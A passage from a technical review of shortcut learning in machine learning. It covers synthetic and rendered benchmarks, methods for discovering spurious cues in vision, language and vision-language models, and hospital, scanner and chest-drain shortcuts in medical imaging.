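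Their dataset, SpuCoSun, reverses the usual roles of object and background. The label is the type of place (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure), and the shortcut is an object that a text-to-image model has added. In the fast version, the object for recreational places is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network has more to learn before it can use the shortcut. Corresponding pictures in the two versions are otherwise identical.

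Four types of place and four kinds of object make 16 groups. For each type of place, 98.5% of the training pictures show the usual kind of object, and each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5%. The paper gives 28,092 as the size of the whole training set in one passage and as the number of pictures per class in another, so a minority group has about 35 pictures under the first reading or about 140 under the second.

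SpuCoAnimals, from the same team, uses real photographs from ImageNet. It has four classes: landbirds, which usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,500 training pictures, about 500 of them with the unusual background.

The table gives worst-group accuracies. SPARE trains a network briefly, clusters its outputs within each class, and draws balanced samples from the clusters. PDE, group balancing and Group DRO use group labels in training. The researchers tuned every method on a validation set with group labels.

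| Method | Group labels used, apart from tuning | SpuCoSun, fast | SpuCoSun, slow | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% | 39.0% |
| JTT | None | 63.5% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| SPARE | None | 66.3% | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| EIIL | None | 64.4% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation | 66.0% | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| DFR | Validation | 68.2% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| Group balancing | Training | 64.4% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
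| Group DRO | Training | 64.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| PDE | Training | 66.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% |

The slow shortcut hurt ERM less but was harder for JTT and SPARE, which lost 7.7 and 4.1 points. Joshi and colleagues found that when the shortcut takes longer to learn, the briefly trained network relies partly on the core feature, and the inferred groups are less accurate.

They draw this conclusion about group inference in general, but EIIL did about as well with the slow shortcut as with the fast one. They write that it falls far behind methods that use group labels, but it was only 1.7 points behind PDE and slightly ahead of Group DRO.

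Benchmarks made from photographs can also be hard. The best method reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals, compared with 91.6% for the best method on Waterbirds in the same experiments. Joshi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of groups. The gap between PDE's average and worst-group accuracy was larger on datasets with more groups: 2.1 points on Waterbirds (four groups), 7.9 on UrbanCars (eight) and 10.1 on the slow version of SpuCoSun (16).

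Some of that growth probably comes from taking the lowest of more scores. SpuCoSun has about 250 test pictures per group, so if a network's true accuracy were 75% on all 12 minority groups, the lowest of the 12 scores would still be 4 or 5 points lower by chance. The datasets also differ in many ways besides the number of groups, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run a controlled comparison.

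### Rendered objects

Spawrious and SpuCoSun build correlations into their training sets to test mitigation methods. Researchers can also use rendered scenes to test a model already trained on photographs, by changing many properties of an object in turn.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator for testing a wider range of shortcuts. The user supplies 3D models of objects and lists what to vary, such as background, position, size and texture. The simulator renders scenes with different combinations of these and records which scenes the classifier gets wrong.

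Leclerc and colleagues used it to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. When they replaced an object's surface with animal skin, such as a zebra's or crocodile's, accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on pictures the network had previously classified correctly. The network tended to classify objects by texture instead of shape.

To test the effect of backgrounds, they rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The network recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, the reverse of what we would expect if it were using the usual surroundings of mugs as a shortcut. Clutter seems to be a better explanation, since accuracy was lower against backgrounds with more edges. A drop in accuracy after a change of background therefore does not by itself show that a network uses the background as a shortcut.

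The simulator can also find errors that depend on a combination of two changes. The network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed to do so in one sunlit mountain scene.

*PUG* uses Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to render datasets in advance. One of them, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Because each animal appears on every background, researchers can choose which combinations to leave out of training.

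In one test, a ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds recognised animals on the other 14 with 80% accuracy. Accuracy dropped considerably when the training set had only 30 backgrounds. Surprisingly, it also dropped when a few of the animals appeared on every background in training. The model may have learned a shortcut, using the backgrounds that the other animals lacked as evidence for those few. But the same change helped when the researchers held out textures, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy.

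PUG: ImageNet is a test set for models trained on ImageNet. It has 724 objects from 151 classes, and it varies the background, size, texture, lighting, camera angle and pose. These are some of the accuracies, next to each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Model | ImageNet | Size varied | Texture varied | Background varied | Lighting varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
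| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

The comparison doesn't include each model's accuracy on the same rendered objects with nothing varied, so these scores don't measure how much each change lowers accuracy. Some of the gap between 81.5% and 29.5% may come from the rendering.

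PUG: ImageNet also varies only one factor at a time, so it would miss a failure that depends on two factors, like the orange's. Testing every combination would be impractical even with complete control over the images. It would require about 6.6 billion images, which would take more than three years to render at the reported speed of one second per image on each of 64 processors.

### Snow by degrees

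Rendering requires a three-dimensional model of every object, and weather such as snow is hard to simulate. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an image generator to make 14 changes of weather or artistic style at five levels of severity.

To get different levels, they train a small add-on to the generator for each class and each change. If θ is the generator's original parameters and Δ is the adjustment that adds snow, the new parameters are

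$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\Delta$$

where a larger s produces more snow. The add-on is inactive during the early steps of generation, which largely determine the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape as the snow builds up. For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues can then find the lowest s at which a classifier first gets it wrong.

In tests of more than 40 classifiers, the ranking varied with both the type of image change and its severity. One classifier may do better in light snow and another in heavy snow, so a test at a single severity could favour either.

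### Do the pictures show what they should?

An image generator may not draw what the prompt describes. In *Spawrious*, Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog. The team therefore had a second model caption each picture and kept only the pictures whose captions contained important words, such as "dog". A caption with that word confirms that the picture shows a dog, but not that the dog is the intended breed, such as a corgi.

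A filter can also make a test too easy. Dünkel and colleagues checked their filter against hand-labelled pictures. A common filter based on CLIP caught 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object, but it also threw out 36% of the good ones, particularly the difficult ones. Losing those made a classifier look more robust than it was. The filter by Dünkel and colleagues, which also compares each picture with its unaltered version, caught 88% of the bad ones and threw out 12% of the good ones.

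Even a picture that matches its prompt may contain an unwanted change. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) gives the example of changing an object's material to wood, which also turns it brown, so a test of material would partly be a test of colour. For this benchmark, people also removed pictures of humans and animals facing the camera, to avoid badly drawn faces.

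A generator can create new shortcuts in the same way. If it draws one class slightly differently from another, a network may learn the difference. *TRACTA* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) had a similar problem with simulated event records. Names of targets and locations recurred from one run to the next, so a model could learn the names instead of the intended pattern. *TRACTA* replaced the names with new aliases in every run, but simple cues in the data could still predict some of the answers.

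People can screen generated images for visible faults, as *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) did with pictures from DALL-E 3. But the paper says such pictures might also carry a hidden visual signature that a classifier could use, and a person might not see it. A bias the paper measured on generated pictures also appeared on real ones, which is stronger evidence than screening that the bias doesn't come from such a signature.

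None of these checks helps with a factor the designer never thought of. *Spawrious* varies only backgrounds, and acknowledges that photographs contain other kinds of shortcuts, such as the label on a hard disc in ImageNet. Someone designing a test of cardboard boxes would probably not have thought to include a Chinese watermark. A held-out test on 14 new backgrounds shows whether a network can cope with backgrounds it hasn't seen, but background is still a factor the researchers chose.

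### Do the results agree with photographs?

Accuracy on simulated objects can be a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. Leclerc and colleagues compared the two for a ResNet-18, with each simulated object in an easy position on a white background. These are half of their 16 objects:

| Object | Simulated | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
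| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

Most simulated objects were easier in these conditions, as we might expect. But the network did far worse on the bowl and the mug, perhaps because each class had only one three-dimensional model, which may have been unusual. For finding shortcuts, it matters more whether the same changes cause errors in simulation and in reality. Leclerc and colleagues also ran tests in the physical world and report that the weaknesses they found in simulation were real.

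Researchers can make generated images closer to photographs by adapting the generator. In Dünkel and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of ordinary Stable Diffusion images, and 74% after they tuned the generator's class descriptions to ImageNet. They also compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs, and found similar-looking matches for two example photographs. This is evidence that the generated images look realistic, but classifiers could still rank differently on them than on real photographs.

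The evidence on rankings is limited. *PUG* reports no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and robustness on its rendered objects, but with only 11 models, it could easily have missed a real relationship. For the scores with varied backgrounds, the correlation is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. A weak relationship wouldn't necessarily be a flaw in the rendered images, since they are meant to measure something that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

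A better comparison would use photographs that also test for a shortcut. The results from Joshi and colleagues allow a small one, because they ran the same eight mitigation methods on generated, pasted and real images. These are the correlations with worst-group accuracy on the real photographs in SpuCoAnimals:

| Dataset | How the pictures were made | Correlation with SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|
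| SpuCoSun, slow | Generated objects added to scenes | 0.88 |
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto backgrounds | 0.40 |
| SpuCoSun, fast | Generated objects added to scenes | 0.27 |

With only eight methods, the interval for the highest of these correlations is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98. JTT's low scores also raise that correlation a good deal, and without JTT it is 0.71. The SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals results may also be more similar because both used a pretrained network that the Waterbirds experiments didn't.

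The two versions of SpuCoSun are equally realistic, so realism can't explain why results on the slow version match those on the photographs so much better than results on the fast version do. Part of the reason is that the methods' scores on the fast version are all within 5 points of each other, which makes the methods hard to rank. Scores on the slow version span 14 points because its shortcut uses three kinds of ball instead of one.

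## Can shortcuts be found in real data instead of chosen in advance?

In most of the tests so far, someone chose the shortcut before testing any model. The watermark in ImageNet's photographs of cardboard boxes was an exception, because it was already in the data. Discovery methods search for such shortcuts systematically. They use a trained model's mistakes or internal features to identify a cue that might explain them, then test whether adding or removing the cue changes the model's prediction.

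Salient ImageNet (Singla and Feizi, 2021) was an early attempt to find shortcuts in real data. People judged which features inside a trained network were spurious for each ImageNet class. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach found only a few cues per class, and none for nearly two-thirds of the classes. Later methods use language models to propose most of the candidate shortcuts.

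### Mining a model's mistakes

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question about it and answers in words. Its training data are too large for anyone to record which features go together, so researchers can't define groups as they did for Waterbirds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead. (This is not the team behind *Change is Hard*.) OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. The team narrowed these down in four steps:

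1. GPT-4o examined its mistakes and proposed features that might have misled it, which left 1,717 questions.
2. Two members of the team reviewed these, corrected some of the proposed cues and kept 194 questions.
3. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each.
4. The team kept a cue if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the cue. This left 124.

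In one example, someone holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. The pictures generated for this example would all show sunny weather, and half would include the cue, an umbrella. The finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and, for each question, ten generated pictures that include its cue.

With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. If a model got half the pictures right with or without the cue, a gap that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. If three models made independent errors, at least one would show such a gap about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have no real effect, although two people had judged each one plausible.

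Others have an effect but involve little correlation. In 37% of cases, the model relied on the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the centre when the answer depended on someone sitting in the corner. In a few, it misidentified something as a lookalike, such as a mannequin as a person. The clearest spurious correlations are in the 33% of cases where the model inferred an object or activity from the presence of another object, as when it identified someone walking with ski poles as skiing.

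Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the accuracies, with a random sample of questions from the same four benchmarks for comparison:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with cue | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
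| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below the guessing rate on the original questions. If the questions were merely hard, scores would fall towards that rate, not below it, so the models seem to tend towards the same wrong answers. GPT-4o's score isn't comparable with the others, because these are questions it had already got wrong. The ranking of the other models also means little, because the top two each answered 47 of the 124 questions correctly and the next one answered 46.

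The SpuriVerse paper attributes the gap between its benchmark and the random sample to the cues, but the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways. The generated pictures without the cue would be a closer comparison, but the main results don't include scores on them.

### Does training on some cues help with others?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to resist cues it has never seen. They split SpuriVerse by cue, so that no cue appeared in both training and testing. They then trained two small models on about 87 cues and tested them on 25 others, repeating this with five different splits. Some models trained on the original questions, some on the generated pictures (ten times as many), and some on questions from the random sample:

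| Training data | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, random sample | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Random sample | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and random sample | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

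The "unseen cues" columns give accuracy on the original questions, not on generated pictures. Training on generated pictures roughly doubled that accuracy. Training on a similar number of random questions raised it by 7 points for Llama and not at all for Qwen, so practice with the question format can't explain most of the gain. This result is more hopeful than Alavi's on CIFAR, where training a network to ignore four shortcuts didn't make it ignore four others.

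However, the same training lowered accuracy on the random sample by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. The team suggests that the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. The models may instead have learned to avoid whichever answer seems most obvious, because the answer that the cue suggests is wrong in every generated training picture. That rule would work on unseen misleading cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

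Rejecting the obvious answer would work especially well on questions with only two options, because it leaves the correct one. A guessing rate of 40.7% implies that about five in eight of the questions have two options, if the rest have four. Testing the trained models on the generated pictures without the cue would help show whether they had learned to look at the whole scene or just to avoid obvious answers. They should do well in the first case and badly in the second.

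Warning the models helped less, but it changed their accuracy on the random sample by less than 2 points. When the prompt told the models to describe possible misleading features and then answer without using them, accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen.

### Ranking photographs by a cue

Hosseini and colleagues start from an object instead of a mistake. For a fire hydrant, say, GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in photographs of one, such as a road. Further prompts remove anything that is part of the object or hard to detect. An object detector then scores every photograph for the presence of each remaining cue. For each cue, SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and asks the model under test whether the object is there. It does this with photographs that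 contain the object and with photographs that don't, which gives two measures:

$$\text{recognition gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{hallucination gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, no cue})$$

A positive recognition gap means that the model misses the object more often without the cue, and a positive hallucination gap means that it reports an absent object more often with the cue. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures with no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

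For each object and model, SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap. These are the average shares of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes:

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
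| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the cue with the largest gap inflates the averages. Suppose a model recognised an object in 90% of photographs regardless of any cue. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and 20 independent cues to choose from, the largest recognition gap would be about 8 points by chance. The team found its results statistically significant against a random baseline, but chance probably still accounts for part of each recognition gap. The chosen cue also differs from model to model, and the team warns against using the gaps to compare models.

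In a further test, the team withheld the parts of each picture that showed the object. LLaVA still reported the object in 40.0% of COCO pictures with the cue and 16.4% of those without it. The missing parts may have left a recognisable outline, which could explain why LLaVA reported the object so often even without the cue.

Prompts that warned about misleading cues didn't close the gaps. Some reduced hallucinations, but often by making the model say "yes" less in general. When Qwen2-VL had to describe the picture before answering, its hallucination rate with the cue present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition rate with the cue absent also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%.

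### Waterbirds without training

SpurLens tests models zero-shot, without any training on the task. Hosseini and colleagues argue that Waterbirds and CelebA suit such tests poorly. Both were made for networks that first train on the biased data, and a zero-shot model skips that training. A model may also fail on Waterbirds because the pasted birds look unlike birds in ordinary photographs, not because of the background.

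They describe the two datasets as too easy for such models, but their own results support this only for CelebA. Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ordinary training usually does worst. Its lowest score was 74.8%, on women who aren't blond, and the team found that many of its disagreements with the labels involved hair of an ambiguous colour. On Waterbirds, the team listed the kinds of waterbird in the prompt and asked whether the picture showed one:

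| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by between 13 and 46 points. Qwen's worst-group accuracy is about the same as the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got from a tuned ERM network. Qwen did worst on landbirds on water, whereas trained networks usually do worst on waterbirds on land. A zero-shot model hasn't learned from a training set in which waterbirds are rare. The Waterbirds benchmark can therefore expose a dependence on backgrounds in zero-shot models too, though pasting birds onto backgrounds makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

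### Editing cues out of text

SpurLens compares photographs that happen to contain a cue with photographs that don't, but the two groups may also differ in lighting or object size. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object in *UNMASK* that such a comparison measures correlation, not the cue's own effect. Their method, for text classifiers, edits the cue out of each example and measures the effect of removing it.

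In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never" or "nothing". UNMASK checks and repairs the programs, merges similar ones, and tests which patterns are associated with a label on two separate parts of the data. It ranks the patterns that pass on both parts and selects the top ten.

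For each selected pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove it while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. UNMASK then measures the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label y:

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid\text{edited text})-p(y\mid\text{original text})$$

A pattern counts as verified if this probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The table shows how many patterns remained after each stage for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa:

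| Stage | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| With a working program | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns that match the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| Selected | 10 | 10 |
| Verified on BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Verified on RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The number of patterns drops to ten partly because the researchers set a limit, so the table doesn't show how many of the others would have passed.

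On MultiNLI, removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. Reducing the number of words the two sentences share lowered the probability of "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, by 11 to 15 points. The usual MultiNLI groups cover only negation, so they leave out word overlap, which had the larger effect.

The pattern most strongly associated with a label pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It failed verification on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation in the data needn't influence a model. But the average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

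They also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where words such as "excellent" predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed. This is a useful check that the method doesn't pass every pattern, although it used only one model and one training run.

The CivilComments results are harder to interpret. Six of the ten patterns contain names of demographic groups, and together they recover six of the eight groups that human annotators marked. But the pattern with the largest effect consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Verification can show that a model uses a feature, but someone still has to decide whether it should, as the two-world example with bills and backgrounds implied. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect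 is an upper limit for each pattern.

The programs can also replace group labels. When the researchers used nine of the patterns to define groups for DFR, BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with human-labelled groups.

### Answering without the picture

The wording of a question about a picture can contain a shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers look for such shortcuts before they release a benchmark. The procedure splits the test questions into five parts, trains a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and tests it on the fifth. Over five rounds, the model answers every question without having trained on it or seen any pictures.

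VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. The model scored 24.7% on it before this text-only training and 42.7% after. It could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". If a model can score this high using text alone, the benchmark may overstate how well models understand the videos.

An ordinary test without pictures would miss most of this, because it measures only what a model already knows. By contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge, correctly without the pictures, but training on MMMU's text didn't raise the language model's score. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions without the pictures mostly by using general knowledge. Their procedure finds patterns only in text, so it would miss a watermark or a background.

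### Preference data and agent memory

Researchers have begun to build similar tests for models that learn from people's choices between two responses, which can learn to favour length or flattery over quality. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose such an attribute in advance and use pairs of equally good responses that differ only in that attribute, so any preference between them measures reliance on it. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a preference dataset for cues and found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted people's choices on safety questions, but they didn't test whether any model had learned this. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines AI agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. For instance, an agent given a heating task may retrieve records that mention a microwave, and may learn to go to the microwave whenever a record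 mentions one. Across four datasets, memory improved accuracy on ordinary tasks but also made agents more likely to act on spurious patterns in their stored records.

### What discovery can miss

A method can't test a cue it can't describe. SpurLens considers only things that an object detector can find, and its filters are designed to remove features such as sunlight. UNMASK needs a pattern that a short program can recognise, which excludes topic and style.

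Both methods also rely on a language model to suggest cues. Hosseini and colleagues found that between 42% and 52% of the suggestions from Gemini and Qwen had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list. They take this overlap as evidence that their results don't depend on GPT-4, but it also means that the three models may overlook the same cues, so using a different one may not help much.

Searching through mistakes misses any cue that causes none in the available data. If every photograph of firemen also shows a fire truck, a classifier can use the firemen to recognise the truck without ever being wrong. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, therefore look for cues in a classifier's weights. They use CLIP, which represents pictures and words as lists of numbers that can be compared directly. Each class starts with CLIP's representation of its name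 as its weights, and training moves these weights towards whatever helps to predict the class. After removing words related to any class, the method scores each remaining concept c for class k:

$$s_{k}(c)=w_k\cdot c-\min_{k'}\,(w_{k'}\cdot c)$$

Here w_k is the trained weight vector for class k, and the dot product measures how closely it matches the concept. The score is high if the concept matches this class much better than it matches some other class.

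For the class "fire truck", the method found the shortcut "firemen". The team then generated 1,000 plain pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 pictures from the prompt "firemen and a peafowl". A CLIP model trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in every plain picture but in only 5.3% of those from the second prompt, 93.4% of which it labelled as fire trucks. The method did not need ImageNet to contain a photograph of a peafowl with firemen to find this.

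However, generated pictures can make a cue look more harmful than it is. In another of the team's examples, adding a man reading a newspaper to a picture of a dog led the model to answer "crossword" 36.6% of the time, but some of those newspapers may really have contained a crossword. Text edits can go wrong in a similar way. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 edits that their method had accepted, six had changed the correct label.

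Verification can also reject a real cue if other shortcuts keep the answer the same, as in Alavi's CIFAR experiments. UNMASK is less likely to make this mistake because it measures probabilities, not just answers. SpuriVerse measures accuracy, so the 70 cues that failed its last step may include some that influence the models.

The cues found also depend on the model used for the search. SpuriVerse started from GPT-4o's mistakes, and GPT-4o also helped to explain them, described the scenes for the generated pictures and was one of the three models used to decide which cues to keep. A cue that misleads other models but not GPT-4o could never have entered the benchmark, so a newer model could score well on SpuriVerse and still rely on shortcuts that the benchmark doesn't test. Repeating the search with an unrelated model would help estimate how many cues a single search misses. For example,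 if two independent searches each found 120 cues and had only 30 in common, each would have found about a quarter of the cues such searches can find.

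## Do benchmark gains carry over to medical imaging?

Medical images contain unintended shortcuts. Hospitals use different scanners, very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, and some patients are already being treated when the image is taken. A network can use any of these cues to guess who is ill, and may then miss a patient who has the disease but not the cue.

Most medical studies score a classifier by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

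### Hospitals and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, and the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

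The internal figure mostly reflects the difference between the two hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives 0.861. Within each hospital, where ranking by hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's images did about as well at that hospital, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH.

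Zech and colleagues then made five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUROC | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
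| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on internal test images and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each external figure could be off by about 0.1. The decline in the last column is therefore less certain than the gap between the last two columns.

Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but many other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. The same problem can occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could identify which of the two a portable X-ray came from every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%)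 than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case, in which any difference between two data sources predicted the label perfectly. Following the approach of several earlier teams, they trained a COVID-19 detector on 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on internal test data and badly on external data, although its positive and negative images came from the same region.

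DeGrave and colleagues tested which cues the networks used by swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images, and moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but moving random patches of the same size changed the odds much less.

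*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks could still use differences between data sources after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs, so cropping may not be enough. Group DRO can't help in such a dataset, because two of the four combinations of label and source have no images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) leaves Group DRO and JTT out of its comparisons for this reason, since its artificial shortcuts matched the label in every training image.

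### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a patient whose X-ray shows a drain has probably been diagnosed already. Automatic diagnosis would be most useful for patients without drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, and cites an earlier result of 0.94 and 0.77.

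The gap isn't always that large. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and found scores of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

Drains can also make another attribute look like the cause of a performance gap. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. Once equal shares of the men and women in the test set had drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer who tried to remove information about sex might have been working on the wrong attribute.

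### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that try to store the disease and the shortcut in separate parts of a network's features. They used three datasets:

- Morpho-MNIST has handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
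- CheXpert has chest X-rays. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
- OCT has cross-sectional scans of the retina. The task is to detect deposits called drusen, and the shortcut is an artificial filter that imitates a scanning artefact.

The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. Müller and Berens tested each network on the dataset's original test set, on a balanced one in which the shortcut didn't predict the label, and on an inverted one in which it matched the label in only 5% of the images. The original retinal test images didn't have the filter.

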